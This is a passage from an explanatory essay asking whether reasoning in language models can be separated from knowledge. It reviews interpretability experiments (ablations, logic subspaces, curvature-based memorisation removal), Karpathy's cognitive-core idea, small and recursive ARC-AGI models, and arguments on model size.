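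The result that best supports a general mechanism comes from longer tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that after training on 1,700 programming projects, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code scored between 4.7 and 20 points higher on six outside benchmarks, four of which did not exist when the researchers collected the training tasks. The largest gain amounts to only four more projects, from one to five of twenty very long ones. The researchers conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts, since the original model already knew most of what it needed.

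A habit of finishing work is general in that it helps with many kinds of tasks, and it may explain part of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. But it is rather different from the general intelligence that Spearman and Yudkowsky had in mind. An employee who starts checking their work before handing it in will do better at every assignment, but we wouldn't say they had become more intelligent.

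*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that choosing what to look up is another habit that carries over from mathematics to some other tasks. Some models learned to solve mathematics problems by choosing what to look up in a textbook, while others used passages that the researchers had chosen. The first group gained 4.5 points in reasoning with specialist knowledge and 1.2 in applying systems of rules, but did not improve at everything, possibly because writing proofs is poor practice for following a set procedure. The models that used fixed passages ended up worse than the original model at searching for information.

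*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training models on ordinary chat requests, with a second model grading the answers, improved their mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training with a program that checks for correct answers, however, soon stopped improving open-ended writing. Chat requests are unlikely to teach mathematics, so probably the models already had much of the ability and almost any sensible reward made them use it. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it.

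### The fourth premise

The fourth premise is that enlarging the mechanism of general intelligence raises performance broadly. Developers have raised performance broadly, in freelance work as well as on benchmarks, by enlarging networks, text collections, sets of practice tasks and the time models spend reasoning, often all at once. The premise therefore holds for whole systems, and there is no evidence in the record that this kind of growth is about to stop.

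The training method is general, since the same short procedure works for French, chemistry and programming, but it doesn't follow that a general mechanism inside the model has grown. A general method can produce specialised results, as natural selection did with the bee and the beaver. A larger training run might likewise produce a stronger reasoner or just more separate skills, and we can't tell which from benchmark scores alone.

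Experiments that change fewer things at once favour an answer somewhere between general methods and accumulated knowledge. Longer reasoning helps with many kinds of text problem but hardly at all with images. Some models get better at other subjects after practising one, and some don't. A few working habits, such as looking things up and finishing the job, seem to transfer most reliably. These habits may well be part of general intelligence, but they depend on knowledge the model already has. To scale up reasoning alone, developers would first have to find out which of a model's parameters do the reasoning and which store the facts.

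## Can reasoning be told apart from knowledge inside a trained model?

Researchers can study a language model much more closely than a brain. They can record the activity of every unit, change it, and run the same question again as often as they like. A model processes text in a stack of several dozen layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every word, revises it, and passes it to the next. If reasoning has its own mechanism, researchers should be able to find something in those layers that the model needs for reasoning but not for recalling facts.

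### Finding the parts that matter

Ablating units one at a time would take far too long in a model with millions of them. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates the importance of every unit at once. Researchers start with two inputs that are nearly identical but need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They then calculate, for each unit,

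attribution = (activity on the first input − activity on the second) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" grows when the unit's activity rises by one. If a unit's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A unit that detects plurals but has no effect on the verb has an attribution of zero. Attribution is only an estimate, so researchers usually check it by ablating the units with the highest values.

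A mechanism might also involve every unit in a layer slightly, so no small set of units would stand out. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted sums of the units' activity. In a layer with two units, for example, the sum and the difference of their activity are separate directions, although each depends on both units. A few directions together form a subspace, and researchers can erase the activity within it and keep everything else, or do the reverse.

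### Why one loss is not enough

If an ablation ruins a model's reasoning but leaves its recall of facts intact, the reason may simply be that reasoning is harder. Similarly, someone with a high fever plays worse chess but can still give their own address, which doesn't show that chess has its own mechanism. A double dissociation is much better evidence that reasoning and recall are separate. It requires one change that impairs reasoning but not recall, and another that impairs recall but not reasoning.

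Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanist* a small example that their automated research system found in the language model Pythia-1B. The model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. It then has to say either where James thinks the final is or where it actually is. The system switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and measured accuracy on many questions of both kinds.

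| | What the person believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 switched off | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in higher layers switched off | 100% | 21% |

The last row shows that the second ablation makes the model perfect at reporting someone's belief and ruins the other skill. So reporting a belief isn't just the more fragile skill, as the first two rows alone might suggest.

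Even a double dissociation shows only that each ability needs something the other does not. Cutting the wire to either of a car's headlamps leaves the other working, but both run on the same battery. Two kinds of reasoning could likewise depend on separate parts and still share a large general mechanism.

### A subspace for logic

Hope Kean, whose group had described a brain network for formal reasoning, has looked for a counterpart in AI models. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), Kean and Boix-Adsera gave the models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B short arguments such as "If the lamp is old, it is blue; it is blue, so it is old," which is invalid because a new lamp could also be blue. The models had to answer immediately with 1 for valid or 2 for invalid.

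At a chosen layer, the researchers kept the activity in a small subspace and replaced everything else with its average on unrelated text:

h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Here h is the layer's list of numbers for one word, μ is the average list, and U contains the directions to keep. Multiplying h − μ by UUᵀ keeps only the part along those directions. An automatic search adjusted U until the altered model answered the logic questions as the original did.

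In the middle layers, the subspaces it found had only two of 4,096 dimensions in Qwen and one of 3,840 in Gemma. With everything else in the layer erased, the models still judged 99% of the arguments correctly, but their scores on factual questions, word-list recall and multiplication fell to chance or below. Erasing only the subspace cut accuracy on the arguments from 99% to 51%, where guessing would give 50%, and left the other abilities largely unaffected. The results were almost the same for arguments with unfamiliar phrasing or made-up words.

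This is a clear double dissociation, but Kean and Boix-Adsera go further and call the subspace a "core machinery for logic". A single number per word is not enough to work out whether an argument is valid. By about these layers, a simple statistical classifier could already identify the valid arguments from the model's activity. The subspace may therefore mostly carry the result from the lower layers that compute it to the upper layers that output it. Removing the subspace would then stop the model from answering correctly, even though the subspace doesn't work out validity itself. In Gemma, activity in a two-dimensional version of the subspace also grouped the arguments by their form, so the subspace may carry some information about how the model got the result.

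Near the top of Qwen, the search found only a channel for printing "1" or "2". Erasing it made the model fail every factual question that required one of those answers, but had no effect when the same questions used A and B. The middle-layer results do not have this problem, because most of the other tests also used 1 and 2 and the models still passed them.

Another test used chains of deduction about invented categories, such as concluding that Hannah is a snick because she is a blint and all blints are snicks. Erasing the subspace made the models worse at this, but so did erasing everything outside it. So the subspace seems to contribute to longer reasoning but is not enough for it.

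### Removing the weights used for recitation

Researchers can remove memorized knowledge from a model and see what is left, instead of looking for reasoning directly. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, did this using curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when one changes its parameters in a given direction.

A passage that a model has memorised word for word depends on precise parameter values, so the loss on that passage has high curvature, meaning it rises sharply when those values change slightly. But when the loss is averaged over many texts, parameters that store individual passages look flatter than parameters that many texts rely on. For example, a parameter change that raises the loss by 10 on only one of 1,000 texts raises the average by 0.01, while a change that raises the loss by 0.1 on every text raises the average by 0.1.

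Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied this to OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public. They divided the parameters of certain layers into components that each respond to one input pattern and produce one output pattern. To estimate a component's curvature, they multiplied how strongly ordinary text activates its input pattern by how strongly the loss responds to its output pattern. They then deleted the flattest components in three of the model's 32 layers, keeping those that made up 60% of the total curvature.

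| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

On one set of trivia questions, for example, the score fell from 78% to 65% when the model had to rely on memory, but only from 76% to 72% when it could read a relevant article.

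The drop in mathematics seems to come largely from arithmetic. In an example that Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* also describes, the model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. After the edit, it wrote out the same steps and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 rather than 260. Goodfire compares this to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues are more cautious, because the deleted components may instead have contained a precise calculation method that few other tasks use.

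This caution applies to the whole experiment, because curvature measures how widely the model uses a component and doesn't directly separate facts from methods. Facts that appear often in the training text mostly survived the edit. The model could still name most countries' largest cities, but its score for naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. A very common fact can therefore look like a general mechanism, and a rarely used reasoning method could look like a memory.

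The figures for logic also need care. In one test, the model judges whether an argument is valid, so guessing gives 50%. It scored 54% before the edit and 52% afterwards. It kept 96% of its score, but that score was barely above chance to begin with. Evaluating expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" is better evidence, because the model started at 76% and rose to 81%. But its score fell from 71% to 62% on working out whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point.

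Finally, Merullo and colleagues did not test the reverse by deleting the most curved components to see whether the model could still recite. They found that memorised passages activated the flattest half of the components in one layer 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly. This suggests that the model processes the two kinds of text differently, but it does not show that recitation could survive without the components used for reasoning.

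### One reasoning mechanism or several

Even if reasoning is separate from knowledge, it could consist of several mechanisms. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that roughly correspond to separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model.

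At the average overlap Han and colleagues found, two tasks with 2,000 such neurons each would share about 460 if they belong to the same domain and about 120 if they do not. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 on tasks in other domains. Each domain's neurons mattered most to its own tasks, though the effect was much larger for formal reasoning (32 points) than for social reasoning (8 points). In GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. Differences in vocabulary alone are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern in the newer models.

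This is evidence against a single mechanism that does most of the reasoning in every domain. It is weaker evidence against a general mechanism that supports the specialised ones, because attribution patching can detect only units whose activity differs between two versions of a question. A unit that helps the model follow instructions, for example, might be equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Its attribution would then be zero, even if the model could not do any arithmetic without it. Factor analysis similarly cannot detect abilities that do not vary.

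Anthropic may have found a mechanism of this more general kind in its Claude models in 2026. The mechanism, called the J-space, is a set of activity patterns that represent concepts the model is using but may not have written down. For example, once the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

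The J-space is probably the best candidate for a general mechanism inside a language model, because so many tasks draw on it. But this result again shows a loss in only one direction, and the abilities that survived sound easier than the ones that disappeared. The J-space may also be where other parts of the model exchange information, rather than where reasoning happens. Removing it could then disrupt reasoning that happens elsewhere, just as taking away an office's noticeboard could stop all its complicated projects.

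### Fast and slow answers

A simpler way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to compare a model's answers with and without written reasoning. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models under two conditions. In the fast condition, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the slow condition, it reasoned in writing first. They took accuracy in the fast condition as a measure of knowledge, and the difference between slow and fast as a measure of reasoning:

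reasoning gain = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

Reasoning helped far more in some subjects than in others. On a general test, it raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but by close to zero in biology and medicine. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points in history and 3 in political science. Reasoning cannot supply a date the model has not learned, and it can change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reasoning corrected 13.8% of all answers but changed another 17.7% from right to wrong, which lowered its overall accuracy.

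Larger models improved mainly in the fast condition. Llama's accuracy there rose from 35% with one billion parameters to 81% with 70 billion, while its reasoning gain rose only from 0.1 to 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning. However, a model that already gets 81% right has few mistakes left to correct. The larger Llama corrected 38% of its mistakes, compared with 29% for the smaller one, and changed only 7% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 53%. Training seems to matter more than size. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, gained 7.9 points, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size gained 1.5.

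The bigger problem is that a model can reason even when it answers immediately. Kean and Boix-Adsera's models also had to answer immediately, and they judged 97% of arguments about made-up words correctly. They cannot have memorised those answers, so they must have done some reasoning within their layers. Yang and colleagues' method would count all of that reasoning as knowledge.

They also propose that knowledge lies in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones, because in two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, activity in the two conditions was similar in the lower layers but differed in the higher ones. But the higher layers prepare what the model will write next, and the two conditions call for different text, so those layers would probably differ even without extra reasoning there. Goodfire's edit is also evidence against the proposal, since it removed much memorised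 text, and some facts, from layers 23 to 25 of 32.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between knowledge and reasoning in a model's ordinary processing, without deleting parts of the model or comparing fast and slow answers. They sorted 24 benchmarks by whether most questions require recall or several steps of inference. One of their first measures was how many of a layer's values are close to zero just before the model answers. It did not reliably distinguish the two groups, and adding "Answer:" to the end of every question largely reshuffled the results.

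A second measure worked better. At each layer of three models, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess the correct option from the model's activity before it answered. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier beat a baseline guess by 69 percentage points on science questions and 22 on biomedical ones, but by 18 on logic and 11 on mathematics. With Llama and OLMo models, it barely beat the baseline on logic or mathematics. The difference between subjects remained when all the benchmarks used the same instructions.

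The most obvious interpretation is that the model has a remembered answer ready before it writes anything but has to work out an answer that needs reasoning. The classifier's task could also be harder in mathematics because wrong options often resemble the right one. The researchers describe their findings as associations and do not claim to have found separate mechanisms. They also compared 16 models and, like Yang and colleagues, found that knowledge rises more steadily with size than reasoning does, though larger models often differ in design and training too.

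### Tasks that are hard to label

All these results depend on which tasks the researchers call reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* classes the common-sense test CommonsenseQA as reasoning, while Merullo and colleagues say it does not fit neatly into any of their categories. Han and colleagues treat the question of whether a hollow rubber duck will float as physical reasoning, but someone could answer it from knowledge of rubber ducks.

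Arithmetic is the hardest case to classify as reasoning or knowledge. Yang and colleagues find that reasoning helps most in mathematics, and Han and colleagues find that arithmetic shares neurons with logic and computer code. Yet Goodfire's edit damaged arithmetic about as much as recall of facts, and multiplication still worked after Kean and Boix-Adsera erased the subspace for logic. These findings are compatible if a mathematical problem combines several operations. Deciding to multiply 4 by 20 and then add the result to another number is a kind of planning, while knowing that 4 × 20 is 80 may be closer to recall. If so, "reasoning" and "knowledge" are poor labels for whole tasks, and researchers would do better to test the steps separately.

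### How separable reasoning is in present models

Some kinds of reasoning can be separated from knowledge. The best evidence is for one-step logical arguments. Models can lose the ability to handle these while keeping their facts, or lose access to their facts while keeping the ability. There is also good evidence that formal, physical and social reasoning depend on partly different neurons. For reasoning in general, the results from Goodfire and Anthropic show only one of these two kinds of loss.

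Reasoning is localised in a weaker sense than an engine is, because an engineer can find and erase a reasoning mechanism without being able to cut out a piece of the network that contains it. Han and colleagues found neurons for all three kinds of reasoning in the same middle and upper layers, and a subspace can involve every unit in its layer. Mechanisms that overlap in this way can still be told apart, just as a receiver can pick out one radio station by its frequency although all stations share the same air.

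None of these studies shows that reasoning is compact. The subspace of one or two dimensions contains a signal at only one layer. About 20 layers of computation come before it, and nobody has written down the method those layers use.

No one has shown that the mechanism can be extracted, either. In all these experiments, the rest of the model kept running. Kean and Boix-Adsera altered a single layer, so the layers below could still process the argument and those above could still turn the verdict into an answer. Goodfire's edited model came closer to what the second premise requires, because it reasoned well from facts in a supplied text. But it still had 29 unedited layers and could answer most of the factual questions it had answered before the edit.

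Most of the evidence also comes from fairly small models that anyone can download, and they often answered without writing out their reasoning. The leading models reason at length before they answer. Kean and Boix-Adsera note that such a model might use the same subspace at every step or a different one each time. Only a model that reused the same subspace would look much like it had a single mechanism for reasoning.

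## Can a small model keep the reasoning and leave out the knowledge?

So far, researchers have separated reasoning from recall only inside otherwise intact models. A more direct test would be to build a small model that reasons well, stores little knowledge and looks up the rest. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, calls such a model a cognitive core.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

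Karpathy described this idea in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks pretraining does two unrelated things. The model acquires facts, and it develops what he calls little "circuits and algorithms" for working with whatever text it is given. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep the algorithms, along with strategies for solving problems. The resulting model would detect when it lacked information and look it up.

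Karpathy expects removing knowledge from a model to improve its thinking as well as save space, because models rely too much on what they remember. When he wrote his own code to coordinate eight graphics cards for a program called nanochat, the AI models helping him kept trying to replace it with the standard tool, which appears in most programs of that kind. A model can also recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice, which no person could do. Karpathy considers people's poor memory an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns.

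Some experimental evidence supports this. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on data sets of different sizes. The models memorised individual examples until they reached their storage capacity, and only then came to depend more on general patterns. But today's language models train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times the 3.6 gigabytes it could store at the rate they measured. Shrinking such a model might make little difference to how it learns.

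Karpathy guesses that a good core would need about a billion parameters. He thinks current models are so large mainly because a typical page of their training text is rubbish, such as strings of stock-market symbols, and they use most of their capacity to memorise it. Patel was surprised that the guess was so high. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he estimated had more than a trillion. If that trend continued, a core might need only tens of millions of parameters.

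Karpathy doubted that anything so small could do much. He said a useful core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason through a problem internally. So even he does not expect to separate reasoning from knowledge completely. He wants to remove obscure facts but keep general knowledge.

### Training reasoning first

Karpathy would probably make the core by training a much better model and then having a small one imitate it. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) proposes teaching a model to reason before it learns much about the world.

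The researchers first tested whether existing models could apply familiar methods in unfamiliar programming languages. One language has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Programs in the other, Befunge, can run in any direction across a grid. They gave each model the complete rules and some worked examples, then asked for simple programs that the models could easily write in an ordinary language.

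The six models averaged about 12% in the eight-command language and 29% in Befunge. An earlier version of the paper, *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, gives the scores for each task. OpenAI's o1, the only one of the six with extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, wrote a correct program to copy five characters 95% of the time, but wrote a correct program to sort five items only 1% of the time. In Befunge, GPT-4o wrote a working program to print two-letter words every time after seeing ten examples, but neither it nor o1 ever wrote a working program for factorials.

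Han, Pari and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is tied to the languages they learned it in. That may be partly right, but the tests also require a lot of careful bookkeeping. Swapping two numbers takes many steps when a program can move only one cell at a time, so even a person who understands sorting could easily make a mistake. All six models also date from 2024.

The paper proposes three changes. Developers would train a model by reward from the start, as AlphaZero learned Go, instead of having it predict human text first. The model would begin with artificial games that use a small vocabulary, because a model that produced random words would almost never earn a reward. Finally, the reasoning network would process only a little text at a time and keep its knowledge in a separate memory that it could search and add to.

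To test the first idea, the researchers trained programs to play Go on a small board. A program that learned entirely by reward won every game against one that had only imitated experts. It also won 66% of its games against a program that had imitated experts and then practised for reward, and 92% when a stricter rule kept that opponent close to its original style. The researchers accept that both methods could end up equally good with unlimited training and no such rule.

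They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find vectors at right angles to each other. Training by reward alone raised its score on new problems from 89% to 93%. When the model first learned to imitate correct answers, it ended up scoring 80% on new problems, although it got every training problem right. This shows that imitation can encourage memorisation. But even the best version started as an ordinary language model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to reason without text.

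*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests why training reasoning from scratch would be hard. In its experiments with artificial reasoning tasks, later training produced real improvements only if pretraining had already taught the basic steps. Artificial games might also teach those steps, but Han, Pari and colleagues have not yet shown that reasoning learned in such games carries over to language.

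### How much a billion parameters can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had randomly chosen details, such as a birthday, university and employer. Specifying one of 300 universities takes about 8.2 bits, so the researchers could calculate how many bits a model had stored from how well it predicted these details. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter for facts that appeared 100 times.

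Morris and colleagues used random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels. The measured capacity clearly depends on the data and the training. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion parameters can store 250 to 450 megabytes.

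English Wikipedia has over five billion words (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*). That is 30 gigabytes at six bytes a word, but much of the text is predictable, so it can be compressed. The Hutter Prize rewards programs that compress a one-gigabyte sample of Wikipedia without losing any of it. The record is about 110 megabytes, a ninth of the original size. If the whole encyclopedia compressed equally well, it would be about 3.3 gigabytes, and a billion parameters could hold between 8% and 14% of it.

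Facts take up less room than the exact words that state them. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the facts are spread evenly through those words, Wikipedia's share is at most 3.4 billion bits. A billion parameters could store about 60% of that, but would have no room left for reasoning.

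A billion-parameter model can therefore be quite knowledgeable, so its size alone doesn't make it a cognitive core. It also isn't obviously compact, since even 250 megabytes is more than three times the 75 megabytes that Yudkowsky allowed for the useful part of the human genome.

### Small language models

Small models have improved greatly. Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* compares GPT-3, which probably had 175 billion parameters, with a much newer Google model with about three billion. On MMLU, an exam covering language, mathematics and general knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 44% and the small model about 65%.

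One reason is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. If the training text says "one plus one is two", ordinary training penalises a model for giving probability to "2", just as it does for "sausage". A large model would give "2" a high probability and "sausage" almost none. A small model that copies all these probabilities learns much more from each sentence.

Factual knowledge does not compress in the same way. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that cannot be worked out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure journal was founded. Li tested 93 downloadable models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that size accounted for 91% of the variance in their scores. Across 100 models, release date made no detectable difference to scores once size was taken into account. Ability per parameter,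 by contrast, doubles every three and a half months, according to an estimate Li cites. On MMLU, a 2026 model with seven billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion.

Li concludes that developers can compress skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but not facts. This is probably the best evidence that a cognitive core is possible. However, MMLU also tests factual knowledge, so some of the improvement may come from better learning of common knowledge. Li's results show that small models can improve a lot without learning more trivia, but they don't show that these models could do without the rest of their knowledge.

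### Models that look facts up

Small models can make up for some missing facts by searching for them. In 2021 DeepMind built RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters that retrieved similar passages from an enormous database as it wrote. It predicted many kinds of text about as well as GPT-3, which was more than twenty times larger.

Looking something up can also work better than remembering it. Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a vague memory of a book read a year ago, and the text it is processing to working memory. Patel estimated the difference for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The parameters can hold only about 0.07 bits per token (a word or word fragment) of training text, while the model stores 320 kilobytes of temporary data for each token it is processing, about 35 million times as much.

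But retrieval requires deciding what to look up. Han, Pari and colleagues complain that most systems fetch text by a fixed measure of similarity and then give the model a long document to process. A mathematician might instead look up one theorem, try it, and then realise they need a different one. The researchers want the model to learn when to search and what to write down, and Karpathy's core would need that skill too.

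### Tiny networks and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Some much smaller networks seem to reason with hardly any knowledge. Their best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a series of tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence. The first two versions use puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a rule is applied, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom and the largest turns red. Each puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only simple concepts such as movement and counting. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle.

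The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) has 27 million parameters, about a fortieth of Karpathy's estimate. Its design imitates the brain by passing results back and forth between a slow network for planning and a fast one for details. Its developers reported that it solved about 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on roughly 1,000 examples, and that it could also solve hard Sudokus and mazes. When ARC Prize tested it on private puzzles, it solved 32%.

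ARC Prize then tested where this success came from and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well, so the brain-like hierarchy contributed little. Feeding the network's answer back into it for repeated correction contributed much more. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) similarly attributes the gains mostly to repetition.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps the repetition without the hierarchy. It has one network with seven million parameters, which holds a draft answer and a kind of scratchpad. The network revises the scratchpad several times, uses it to improve the draft, then repeats the process. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gave the paper about it a first prize of $50,000. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store at most about three megabytes, roughly the size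 of a phone photo.

The network had trained on the example grids from the test puzzles, though not on the answers, and it received a label identifying each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that its score dropped to zero when the label was missing or wrong. So although the network looks like a very small reasoning mechanism, it had learned something specific about each puzzle during training and could not work out a new puzzle's rule from its examples alone.

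The scores also depend on voting. The model attempts up to 1,000 copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated or the colours swapped, and gives its most common answers. This raised the score by about 11 percentage points. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model with few parameters can need a lot of computation if it runs the same network many times on many copies of a puzzle.

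An even smaller network, with 76,000 parameters, solves about 20% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It has no earlier training, and for each puzzle it starts from random values and trains only on that puzzle. But its designers, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, built useful knowledge into its structure, such as the fact that a rule usually still works if the whole grid is rotated.

Case and Danger's program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It keeps the best candidates, modifies them and tries again, while hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Combined with the winning neural network from the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53%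 on the competition's leaderboard.

Like the General Problem Solver, AlexNot keeps its method separate from its knowledge and depends on people to supply the knowledge. The approach is not limited to coloured grids, but people had to adapt it to other problems. Case and Danger adapted it to find equations that describe measurements in physics, biology and business.

Small systems do much worse on harder puzzles. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 approaches to ARC-AGI and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two or three between the first version and the second, while the Tiny Recursive Model's fell by a factor of more than five. Large models have done far better, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that AI has overtaken the average human score. That average is rather low, perhaps because some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer.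 One of the most successful systems, described in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, has GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. GPT-5.2's extensive programming knowledge seems to help even on puzzles designed to require almost no knowledge.

### Why reasoning may need knowledge

Goedecke's main objection to the cognitive core is that people learn to reason from concrete examples and can generalize a technique only after using it many times. If a model's reasoning depends on examples in the same way, removing the examples may remove the reasoning too. He adds that large models seem to form broader concepts. A small model may have a pattern of activity for "dog", while a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such concepts, a small model may not have room for them.

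The best-known evidence in people comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon, who had helped create the General Problem Solver, showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, while a beginner placed about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, though later studies found that strong players keep a small one. The master's advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows about 50,000 such groups.

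Besides being facts a player can consult, these patterns direct the player's attention to the moves worth considering. A strong reasoner with a chess encyclopedia but no experience would not know which page to open. Similarly, a patient might tell a doctor that they feel tired and crave salty food, which together can be signs of Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. Someone who didn't know that salt cravings matter might search only for causes of tiredness and get thousands of results.

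Small models have a related problem even when a search succeeds. In 2024 Google researchers gave models questions with retrieved text and checked whether the text contained enough information to answer them. When it did, the best large models usually answered correctly, but smaller ones often gave a wrong answer or none. The smaller models may have lacked background knowledge or reasoned less well, and the experiment could not distinguish the two.

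Han, Pari and colleagues accept that the boundary between reasoning and knowledge is unclear. If someone's coffee is unbearably hot, most people would guess that he pours it into a porcelain cup and not a metal one. They might infer this from how metal conducts heat or remember what people usually do. The researchers argue that a system can store the results of its reasoning for convenience, as long as it can also reason without those stored results.

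### How much knowledge a core would need

Defenders of the cognitive core can accept most of this objection. Karpathy already wants the model to keep a basic education, and a model could drop the founding dates of journals without losing any concept it needs for reasoning.

The knowledge that experts think with may also take up little space. There are 12 kinds of chess piece, counting black and white separately, and 64 squares, so specifying one piece and its position takes about 10 bits. A group of five pieces takes about 50 bits, and 50,000 groups take 2.5 million. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 1.25 million parameters, or about 0.125% of Karpathy's core. A model would also need to know what to do when it recognises each group, which might take several times as many parameters. Even so, a billion parameters could hold this kind of expertise in a hundred or more fields as demanding as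 chess.

This is a rough calculation, since medicine may be much harder to reduce to patterns than chess. But if it is even approximately right, a small model could be an expert in many subjects. Its reasoning would still depend on knowledge, and the model would be small because it had left out trivia.

### Gwern's case for enormous networks

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen agrees with Karpathy that memorising less may go with understanding more, but draws the opposite conclusion about size. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) points out that the human brain has hundreds of times as many connections as GPT-3 has parameters, yet people learn from much less text, remember far less of it and make fewer baffling mistakes.

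Gwern's explanation is that the brain is far larger than it needs to be to store what it learns, and changes its connections in large steps. He suggests training networks with several trillion parameters on small, varied and carefully chosen datasets. Each training step would change the parameters much more than usual, which should make it hard for the network to settle on solutions that depend on precisely remembered details. The network would perform badly for most of its training and then, if Gwern is right, find solutions that generalize much better.

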